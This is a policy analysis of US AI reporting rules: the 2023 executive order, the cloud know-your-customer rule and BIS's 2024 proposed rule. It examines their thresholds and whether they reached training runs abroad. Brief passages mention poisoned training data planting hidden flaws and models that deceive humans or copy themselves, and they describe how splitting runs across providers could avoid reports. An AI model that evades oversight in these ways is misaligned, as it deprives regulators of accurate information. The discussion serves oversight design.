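# Defense Production Act reporting by US frontier AI developers, and whether it reached training runs abroad

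## What does screening cloud customers leave unseen?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2023 order). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a very powerful AI model, and when they acquired a computing cluster large enough to train one. The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in response to the Korean War to secure the goods and services needed for national defence. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of the country's industrial base.

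The reporting duty was short-lived. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, and on 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order. A US company can train a model on machines in another country, and it isn't obvious that the duty would have applied there.

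The 2023 order also set in motion a separate scheme for cloud companies, which rent out computers. They would have had to identify their foreign customers and report some of them to the government. The scheme would not have covered a US developer that trained abroad on computers rented from a foreign cloud company, because of how it defined providers and customers.

### Training runs and rented machines

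A frontier AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. During a training run, the model learns from data as chips repeatedly adjust the weights. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The White House set its provisional threshold at 10^26 operations. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, assuming the chips achieved 34% of their theoretical speed.

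Chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, so operators usually house them in a single data centre and link them with very fast networking. This installation is called a computing cluster, and its speed is measured in operations per second. The 2023 order set a provisional reporting threshold for clusters of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

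A cluster of this size costs so much to build that many developers rent one. Under this arrangement, known as "infrastructure as a service", the provider owns and runs the hardware, and the customer installs its own software on the processing, storage and networking it rents. Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI, which partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic, which partnered with Amazon and Google, as examples of developers tied closely to a provider. Google and Meta ran data centres for their own use.

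When a developer rents chips for a training run, the cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer has and for how long, while the developer knows what data goes into the model, what the model is for and how it does in tests. An official would learn different things about the run from each company.

The 2023 order covered dual-use foundation models, meaning large general models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Anyone who copies such a model's weights has the model, so protection has to be in place during training, and an official who first learns of the model at its release is too late to ask about it. Notice at the start of a three-month run would also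 give a government three months to prepare its own tests. Early notice would not have given the government control over the run, though. Heim and colleagues pointed out that no explicit authority obliged a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

### Who should owe the report

Lawmakers who want such notice have to decide whether to attach the duty to the provider, the territory or the developer.

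Duties on providers have a model in banking. Governments require banks to check who their customers are, a practice called "know your customer" that, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), developed as a defence against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending it to companies that sell computing power on a large scale. There are far fewer of these companies than banks, which makes the job manageable. The better argument, which I think is decisive for anyone who distrusts self-reporting, is that officials can check what a developer tells them against a provider's records. Heim and colleagues made this argument, but noted that it weakens when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from fast progress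 and have strong reasons to collude on a false report.

A duty based on territory would apply to anyone who runs a large cluster in the country, whatever the nationality of the owner or the user. It rests on the territorial principle, which governments commonly invoke for data centres, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States. Enforcement is comparatively easy because inspectors can visit the building. In its plain form the duty would not cover clusters abroad, but a government has some room to argue for a longer reach because the principle also extends to foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home.

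The remaining choice is a person-based duty, which depends on who someone is, not where the activity takes place. The corresponding doctrine is the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. A duty on US developers would therefore also apply to what they do in other countries. The same principle can extend the reach of a duty on providers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* describes data centre operators as "hooks" through which their home government can reach into facilities in other countries. The United States had already used US cloud companies in this way in the CLOUD Act, a 2018 statute that addressed its difficulties in obtaining data they stored in foreign data centres.

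A duty on US cloud providers doesn't cover training runs on machines rented from a foreign company. A duty limited to US territory doesn't cover anything abroad, and a duty on US developers doesn't cover a French developer, even one that trains in Virginia.

The 2023 order used a different statute for each scheme, according to Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements On AI Technologies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients published two weeks after the signing. The Defense Production Act supported the reports on models and clusters. The duties on cloud companies rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad control over transactions with foreign persons once he has declared a national emergency. The order relied on an emergency that President Barack Obama declared in April 2015 over cyber attacks from abroad. Much of what the cloud scheme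 leaves out follows from this choice of statute, since a power over dealings with foreigners is an awkward basis for requiring reports about Americans.

### How the cloud know-your-customer rule would have worked

Screening of cloud customers began as a measure against hackers. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting US servers to steal data or spy, then switching to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers who kept no record of their customers' identities. Commerce asked the public for advice in September 2021 and got 21 comments. The rules were still unfinished when the 2023 order added AI to them. Section 4.2(c) of that order called for reports on foreign customers who train large models, and section 4.2(d)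 called for identity checks by foreign resellers.

The Department of Commerce proposed all of this on 29 January 2024 in a single cloud know-your-customer rule (the "cloud rule"), *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took comments on the proposal until 29 April.

The duties fell on any "U.S. person" that offered infrastructure as a service. The Department of Commerce (2024) defined a US person as a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organised under US law, or anyone located in the United States. The definition included foreign branches, which are offices abroad that are legally part of a US company. It excluded foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies formed under another country's law, even if a US cloud company owned all of them. Commenters had asked for this exclusion, arguing that the January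 2021 order did not cover foreign subsidiaries. US companies that resell another firm's computing power also had to comply.

The location of the machines mattered much less. The definition of a US cloud product included any product that a US person owned or that operated on US territory, so the rule covered a data centre in Ireland that belonged directly to a US cloud company.

Each provider had to write and maintain procedures for identifying its customers, called a "customer identification program". It first had to establish whether a prospective customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. The provider had to collect the names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses and telephone details of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, along with the IP addresses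 from which they used the account. It then had to verify their identities, by documents or otherwise, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Once a year it had to certify to the Department of Commerce that its program was up to date.

If the customer and all of its beneficial owners turned out to be US persons, nothing else in the rule applied to the account.

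**Foreign resellers.** A foreign company can open an account with a US provider and resell the capacity to customers the provider never deals with. Commerce had no easy way to regulate such resellers directly, so it proposed requiring US providers to work only with resellers that ran their own customer identification programs. A provider would have to give Commerce a reseller's written program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller failed to fix the program's faults.

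**Reporting large training runs.** This was the part that the 2023 order added, and it came in section 7.308 of the proposed text. A provider owed a report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability, and a provider could not escape by taking care not to find out. The Department of Commerce gave worked examples:

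- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model of the relevant kind on a US provider's machines.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them for such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and finds after training has begun that the model will meet the conditions after all.
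- A US company trains such a model for a foreign client on equipment that it keeps in a third company's building. The US company owes the report, and the landlord doesn't.

The provider had 15 days to file. Signing an agreement could itself be the transaction that started this period, so the report could well arrive before the run began. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which had to pass the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Besides identifying the customer, the provider had to estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and completion dates, name the model of chip, describe how the trained weights would be stored and protected, and disclose any incident in the past four years in which somebody had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code.

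Commerce could exempt a provider with a good enough anti-abuse program from the identification duties, but not from the training reports. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

The scheme could have missed large training runs even by the foreign customers of US clouds it was meant to cover. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for a reportable model later, in separate notices. Until then, the White House had set an interim test that required both more than 10^26 operations and training on a cluster of at least 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. (For the developers' own reports under the Defense Production Act, the interim test for a general model was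 the number of operations alone.) At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, a cluster with a peak speed of about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second would complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is well under half the speed in the interim test, so a foreign customer willing to train for three months could have exceeded the operations threshold without triggering a report.

Customers could also divide a training run between providers, in which case the developer would know the size of the whole run but each provider might see only its part. Heim and colleagues described how a developer might do this so that neither provider's records show a run above the reporting threshold. They proposed monitoring the rate at which a customer uses computing power as well as the total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggested that providers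 share information to catch evasion, but the training-report section of the cloud rule did not require such sharing.

From billing records and basic technical data, a cloud provider can probably tell that a customer is running a large training job and how much computing power it has used. But Heim and colleagues found that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what data went into the model or which safety tests the developer ran. The provider would have had to get the information for several items on the Commerce form, such as past thefts of model weights, from the customer.

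### One training run, four arrangements

Suppose a US developer and a foreign developer each want to carry out a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on a rented cluster fast enough to meet the interim test. The US developer is a Delaware company whose beneficial owners are all US persons. The foreign developer is a French company with no presence in the United States. Each can rent from a US cloud company or from a Norwegian one that owns its machines and keeps them in Norway. The table shows what Commerce would have learned under the cloud rule.

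| | Rents from the US provider | Rents from the Norwegian provider |
|---|---|---|
| **French developer** | The provider reports the run within 15 days | No report, because the provider is not a US person |
| **US developer** | No report, because the customer is not a foreign person | No report, because the provider is not a US person and the customer is not a foreign person |

Commerce would have learned of one run in four. That is only a mild criticism, because the drafters were concerned with foreign attackers on US infrastructure, and a French customer on a US cloud is exactly the case they had in mind.

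Under the cloud rule, the government would have learned nothing from a US provider about a US developer's training run, even if the machines were in the United States, because the rule stopped applying to an account once the provider was satisfied that it was dealing with US persons. The 2023 order left such runs to the developer's own report under the Defense Production Act, and nobody was to check that report against the provider's records. Heim and colleagues recommended that US providers also identify domestic customers who train at the frontier, so that officials could make that check, but they thought this would probably take new legislation. In their view, the emergency powers were suited to scrutinizing foreign persons, while the Defense Production Act let the government collect information for industrial assessments but did not provide a standing channel for checking compliance.

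A cloud rule is even less likely to reach a developer that trains on its own machines, as Google does, because there is no rental or customer to screen. It would cover that training only if its drafters included in-house use.

The US developer in Norway falls outside the screening rules for two reasons, because its provider is not a US company and it is not a foreign customer. Removing only one of these obstacles would not have helped. If Commerce had extended the reports to domestic customers, as Heim and colleagues wanted, the Norwegian company would still have had no obligations, because it is not a US provider. If the Norwegian company had instead resold capacity from a US provider, that provider would have had to make it identify its customers, but no report would have been required once it found that this customer was a US person.

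The cloud rule also misses a US developer that trains in Norway with a US cloud company. The provider is covered, because the rule applies to machines that a US person owns in any country, but no report is due on an American customer, wherever it trains.

Oddly, Commerce would have learned of the run if the US developer rented the cluster through a London subsidiary, but not if it signed the contract itself. Under Commerce's draft definitions, a subsidiary that the Delaware company sets up in London is a foreign person, so a US provider renting it the cluster would have to report a foreign customer training a large model. A French developer could likewise rent through a Delaware company, which would be a US person. But the reports also covered transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, which ought to catch a company that merely acts for its French parent, if the provider finds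 out.

The French developer's run in Norway falls outside all of these duties, and screening may lead to more such runs. In 2021, some commenters on the plan warned the Department of Commerce that foreign customers might move to providers headquartered in other countries, though they were referring to another part of the plan, the power to bar particular customers or countries. Heim and colleagues expected the same to happen to any country that regulates its cloud industry alone, and concluded that such oversight needs an international agreement. That is probably right for a French company using Norwegian machines, because the United States ordinarily has no authority over either party.

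The United States can still regulate the Delaware company, because it can regulate its own nationals wherever they act. It needs no agreement with Norway or cooperation from the Norwegian provider, only a duty on the developer that applies abroad. The Defense Production Act reports were a duty on developers. Whether they would have covered this run depends on whom BIS meant by "covered U.S. person", its term in the 2024 proposed rule for those who had to report, and on whether it mattered where the training took place.

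## What did the 2023 executive order make AI developers report?

In section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from model developers and holders of very large computing clusters. The order did not itself oblige any company to report. The stated purpose was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The section contained no reporting form, filing dates or penalty, so the Department of Commerce had to work these out.

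### What a developer had to disclose

The duty to report models fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The word "potential" was needed because the definition depends on how well a model performs dangerous tasks, which nobody can be sure of before training it. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, mostly weights), learn from broad data and be useful in a wide range of contexts. A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards to the version it released. The order did not specify what counted as demonstrating an intent, though a public announcement would presumably have been enough.

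These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects. The first was any ongoing or planned activity related to training, developing or producing the model. The government wanted early notice, so the Delaware company in the previous section would have had to report its run of 2 × 10^26 operations while the run was still a plan, although the order did not say how far ahead. The company would also have had to describe its physical and cybersecurity protections against "sophisticated threats" to the training process. An intruder who slips corrupted data into a training run can give the finished model a hidden flaw, which the developer may struggle to find afterwards by looking at the weights.

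A developer also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. A developer that trains on rented machines may own the weights while the cloud company stores a copy, and a business partner may hold another copy under licence. For an official worried about theft, a list of where copies exist is probably more useful than the owner's name.

The last subject was the result of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous capabilities in a model, as an attacker would. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, 270 days to write guidance on these tests, and companies would then report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four matters:

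- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that the model could copy or spread itself.

Developers also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's results on these tests. Section 4.2(a) required them to report the results of any tests they had run, but did not require them to test their models. A developer could still release a model with alarming results once it had reported them. The interim list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though the definition of a dual-use foundation model mentioned all three.

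BIS later described the duty more broadly than the order did. In the notice for its 2024 proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it listed four subjects under section 4.2(a)(i). The fourth, which BIS added and the order does not contain, was other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. This catch-all would have let BIS ask about nearly anything, including the location of a training run.

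### Who had to report, and where

The order required a much wider group to report computing clusters than to report models. The cluster requirement covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This could include a university, or a cloud company that rented out its machines and trained no models. It is less clear whether a developer that only rents a cluster "possesses" it, and the order did not define the term.

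The order expressly required location only in reports on computing clusters. A developer that rented its machines had to report the training run, but none of the three subjects in its report expressly included where the run took place. Commerce could reasonably have asked for the location as part of the "activities related to training". Otherwise, the information would have had to come from the cluster's owner. In the example of the Delaware company training in Norway, the owner is a Norwegian company, and the United States would have had a hard time getting a report from it.

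Section 4.2(a) did not mention the nationality of the "companies" it covered, and neither part of the duty was confined to activity on US territory. The cloud provisions in section 4.2(c), by contrast, applied to "United States IaaS Providers" (infrastructure as a service) and their dealings with a "foreign person". The order took its definitions of both terms from the January 2021 order on cloud companies, but it did not define "company".

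The drafters therefore knew how to write nationality into a duty and left it out of this one, which weakly supports a wide reading. Taken literally, "companies" would include a French developer training a model in France, but it is hard to believe the president meant to demand red-team results from it. More likely, the drafters were thinking of a handful of US firms and left Commerce to define which companies were covered. BIS did so eleven months later, when it introduced the term "covered U.S. person".

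### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model or cluster reportable, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary had to update the conditions regularly but had no deadline for the first set. Until they existed, the White House thresholds applied:

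| | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI, plus conditions on networking and location |

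Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers that can have a fractional part. Most AI training uses floating-point operations. Both types counted toward the threshold, so a developer could not get below it by switching from one to the other.

The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, meaning the letters of DNA, RNA or proteins. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching the higher threshold would take 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. Reaching the lower one in the same time would take about 60 chips, which many university laboratories could rent. The order did not explain the lower threshold, but biological models are generally much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold designed for chatbots would have missed them.

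The biological threshold doesn't fit the definition of a dual-use foundation model well. A protein model trained with 10^23 operations may have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires, and protein sequences aren't obviously "broad data". Yet section 4.2(b) applied the reporting requirements to "any model" over the threshold. Until Commerce acted, the number of operations probably replaced the definition, since otherwise the biological threshold would have had almost no effect.

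The order was similarly inconsistent about timing. The interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while section 4.2(a) covered training that a company had only planned. A lawyer could have argued that no report was due until the run was over. That reading would have defeated the point of including plans, and Commerce never adopted it. Its 2024 proposed rule applied to runs planned up to six months ahead.

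The order set three conditions for clusters. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and together they had to have "a theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected even if the fast links between them run through other machines.

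The single-data-centre condition left a gap. A company with two clusters in neighbouring data centres, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have had to report either cluster, even if it linked them and used both for one training run. It would still have had to report the model if the run used more than 10^26 operations. The order also did not specify how to measure speed. AI chips can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster near the threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the number format. The 2024 proposed rule dropped the single-data-centre condition and changed the networking figure.

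### The survey of January 2024

The Department of Commerce had no regulation ready within the 90 days, so it used a BIS section 705 survey instead. BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline.

The Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, announced the survey at a public event the same day. The news report *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government* quoted her as saying that it required companies to notify her department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data for review. Her claim went further than the order. The interim thresholds covered only the very largest models, and companies answer a survey at a particular time, so it would not by itself produce a notice for every new model. The journalists expected the requirement to give the government information about projects at OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but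 the department did not publish a list of companies with the announcement.

BIS wrote in the Federal Register in September that the survey was mandatory and that it had gone to "companies identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The survey collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". BIS did not name the companies, say how many there were, explain how it had identified them or reproduce the questions. The questions presumably covered training plans, weights, red-team results and clusters, because section 4.2(a) required companies to report on those, but their wording and level of detail remain unknown.

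On this description, the survey was also narrower than the order because it went only to developers of models, whereas section 4.2(a)(ii) covered anyone with a large enough computing cluster. A company that ran such a cluster for others and had no plans for a model of its own would not have received the survey, unless BIS interpreted "developing" very broadly.

Outsiders could tell so little that in September 2024, lawyers commenting on the proposed rule in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce issues proposal to require reporting* were still inferring that the White House's January announcements had referred to this survey.

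### What officials said about the answers

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, a fact sheet of 29 January 2024, said the government had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information, especially safety test results. It said they "now must" also report large computing clusters. BIS had issued a mandatory survey three days earlier, which supports the claim that developers had a duty to report but does not show that any had yet complied.

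In an interview reported the same day in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar. Section 4.2(a), however, required companies only to report. Boak also noted that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two developers' results might not have been comparable.

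The clearest statement about the answers came nine months later, in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet of 30 October. Officials said that the companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. The fact sheet did not name the companies, give their number or include any findings. Together with BIS's reference in September to companies that had "completed the survey", it is good evidence that at least some companies answered. These statements don't show whether every recipient answered, or how fully.

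The claim about red-team results is puzzling, because no publicly known model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. If companies had to report only on models above this interim threshold, they should have had few or no results from finished models to report. A developer may have secretly trained a model above the threshold, but companies more likely reported tests on smaller models, either because BIS asked for them or because they chose to include them. Raimondo's description of the survey as covering every new large language model supports this explanation.

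BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, a strange range from an agency that had already surveyed the industry. It may have been vague to protect confidential answers, or it may not have known the number. Zero is compatible with the White House's claim about clusters only because a cluster can be "capable" of a very large run without reaching 10^20 operations per second, as the arithmetic in the previous section shows.

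Outside observers could not confirm much. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups kept a public tracker of the order. They recorded the White House's claim that both reporting duties were "implemented", but rated them "in progress" on the evidence they could verify. One reason was that Commerce had not said which companies had to comply. Another was that an ongoing duty to report cannot be finished, so the rating did not mean Commerce had failed. By 31 May 2024 they had found no further conclusive evidence. In its review of the first 90 days, Stanford HAI (2024) did find more openness about carrying out this order than any earlier order on AI.

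Some of the secrecy had a legal reason. Section 705 prohibits the government from publishing information that companies submit in confidence, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Companies would have been reluctant to describe their security measures without this protection. But publishing a blank questionnaire or the number of recipients would probably not have exposed anyone's secrets. For another section 705 survey, on the use of older types of chips from Chinese manufacturers in US supply chains, the Bureau of Industry and Security published an explanation and answers to frequently asked questions. Its public statements on the AI survey contained nothing comparable.

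The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have regarded the survey as a trial, calling it a "pilot" in its press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The order had required information on an ongoing basis, and the survey answers would soon be out of date as developers' plans and clusters changed. Under the proposed rule, companies that had already answered would have had to report any additions or changes since the survey, and then report again every quarter.

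## How would the 2024 proposed rule have worked?

BIS published the 2024 proposed rule in the Federal Register on 11 September and took comments for a month. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the industrial survey regulations in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under that section, a company would have sent BIS a short notice every quarter and then answered any questions BIS sent back, whereas a survey ends once companies return it.

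The duty fell on any "covered U.S. person", which for the moment can be read as a US company. It began when the company engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to do so within six months. There were two such activities:

- conducting any AI model training run that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with data centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines.

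### What counted toward the thresholds

BIS kept the 2023 order's threshold for training runs but changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, so one split between neighbouring buildings would have counted if the links between them were fast enough and qualified as "data center networking", a term BIS did not define. It also tripled the minimum networking speed, so clusters with 200-gigabit links would no longer have counted. BIS gave no reason for either change.

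BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That includes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to improve its behaviour or its skill at particular tasks. The definition leaves open whether a developer should add the operations used in fine-tuning to those used in the original training. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would have been over the threshold only if the two were combined. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, called the definition unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

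BIS did specify, in a note, how to count the multiply-accumulate steps that make up most of neural network training. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). BIS counted this as two operations, which it called the industry convention, so a run of 6 × 10^25 steps would have counted as 1.2 × 10^26 operations and required a report. Without the note, a company could have halved its total by counting each step as one operation. BIS also excluded gains from "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, when measuring a cluster's speed. Manufacturers sometimes advertise speeds that assume sparsity.

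CCIA asked BIS to draw on principles for measuring training compute published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, made the same request in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

BIS left models trained primarily on biological sequence data out of section 702.7. The 2023 order had set a threshold of 10^23 operations for them, but BIS said only that it would cover them in a separate survey. Until that survey, a company could have trained a protein model with 5 × 10^23 operations without sending a quarterly notice. The survey would also have had to define "primarily". *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, compares a model whose training data is 60% biological with one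 whose data is 40% biological but twice as large. The second model trains on a third more biological data, but only the first would be covered if "primarily" meant more than half.

### From operations to chips and days

A cluster at the threshold needs 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real clusters are slower because their chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, the same run takes 34 days.

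Nvidia rates its H100 chip at roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so a cluster at the threshold would contain about 100,000 of them, or half as many if BIS counted 8-bit operations. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10^26 operations.

| Peak speed (operations per second) | Approximate number of H100 chips | Days at full speed | Days at 34% utilisation |
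|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 11.6 | 34 |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 23 | 68 |
| 3.8 × 10^19 | 38,000 | 30 | 90 |

Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 chips for a 90-day run implies a lower speed for each chip.

The two smaller clusters are below the cluster threshold, but a company that used one of them for such a run would still have had to report the run. Notices were due every three months, so a run on the largest cluster, which takes little more than a month, could have started and finished between two of them.

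### A run planned in April for September

Suppose that BIS had finalised the rule and it was in force in 2025. On 1 April, the Delaware company from the earlier example decides on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, to start on 1 September on a rented cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster is in Virginia, so the example does not raise the question of foreign machines. At 34% utilisation, the run lasts 68 days. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented, because the proposal set no deadlines for BIS.

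| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company emails its first notice, which covers activities planned until 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Answers are due, 30 calendar days after the questions |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete |
| 24 June | A corrected version is due, 14 days later |
| 1 July | BIS asks the company to clarify some answers |
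| 8 July | Clarifications are due, 7 days later, unless BIS grants an extension |
| 15 July | The second notice covers plans until 15 January 2026 |
| 1 September | The run begins |
| 15 October | The third notice is due while the run is under way |
| 8 November | The run ends |
| 15 January 2026 | The fourth notice covers the quarter in which the run ended |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | The company sends seven quarterly affirmations that it has nothing to report |

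After the seventh affirmation the company could stop writing to BIS until it had another applicable activity.

The notice of 15 April could have been brief. The law firm Steptoe read the proposal as requiring no standard format at that stage, with the detail to follow in answers to BIS's questions. BIS would have learned of the run four and a half months before it began and received the last clarifications almost eight weeks before. As Steptoe noted, BIS could have collected information but not made a company change anything, so it could not have directly delayed the run even if an answer about security was alarming.

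If a company had ignored the reporting requirement, the government could have compelled it to produce the information, prosecuted it, or both, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024).

The fourth notice in the table depends on which part of the proposal one follows. BIS wrote in its explanation that companies would report both what they had done during the quarter and what they planned for the next six months, and both law firms read the duty that way. But the draft regulation required companies to identify only activities "planned in the six months following notification". Under that wording, the Delaware company might have sent its first affirmation in January and its last in July 2027.

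The difference matters much more for a fast run. Suppose the company decides on 20 April, just after sending a notice, to train with 10^26 operations on the same cluster from 1 May. The run ends on 4 June. By the next notice, on 15 July, the run is no longer planned, so the company could have argued that the text of the draft regulation did not require it to report the run. This looks like a drafting mistake, which BIS could have corrected by repeating its own explanation in a final rule.

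### What BIS would have asked, and why

BIS's questions would have had to address the four subjects it derived from the 2023 order: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and anything else about safety or national security. A company would not have seen the questions until it had sent a notice. Because BIS was using a power to study the defence industry, it gave a defence-related reason for collecting each kind of information.

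BIS justified asking about training plans by arguing that military suppliers increasingly depend on AI. Manufacturers use it to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, to remove noise from the signals that satellites and radar collect, and to detect cyber attacks faster. BIS expected foreign governments to build dual-use foundation models into their own defences and wanted US suppliers to keep up. It said the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, or had the hardware to do so, before deciding whether to stimulate more development.

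BIS justified the questions about security on the grounds that a hostile actor could disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on. The answers would show which models were secure enough for defence products. The law firm Covington & Burling's blog, Inside Government Contracts, advised government contractors that officials might use the survey for this purpose and to find gaps that the government would help companies fill.

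There were two arguments for collecting red-team results. An unreliable model in military equipment could injure or kill people, so the government needed to know how developers had tested it. Adversaries might also use the models to develop weapons, and the defence industry would then have to prepare countermeasures.

Some of these arguments fit an ordinary industrial survey better than others. Such surveys are meant for counting companies and computing clusters, while whether a chatbot helps amateurs to make a biological weapon is mainly a public safety question, though the answer has some bearing on defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security emphasised safety in its press release, describing the information as vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposal contained no such standards.

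In its explanation of the proposed rule, BIS repeated the 2023 order's four kinds of red-team test, which ranged from biological weapons to self-replication, but the draft regulation itself mentioned only "relevant AI red-team testing". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asked BIS in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) to write the four kinds into the text and to refer to NIST's draft guidance. METR also objected to a phrase about measures to "improve performance on these red-team tests". A regulator would not want a model to perform better on a test of how well it helps someone build a weapon.

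None of the four subjects covered computing clusters, even though acquiring one was enough to trigger a notice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a fifth subject in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. BIS could have asked about clusters without this addition, because its questions were not limited to the listed subjects. But the draft regulation did not require BIS to ask about location or total computing power, which the 2023 order had made the core of the cluster report.

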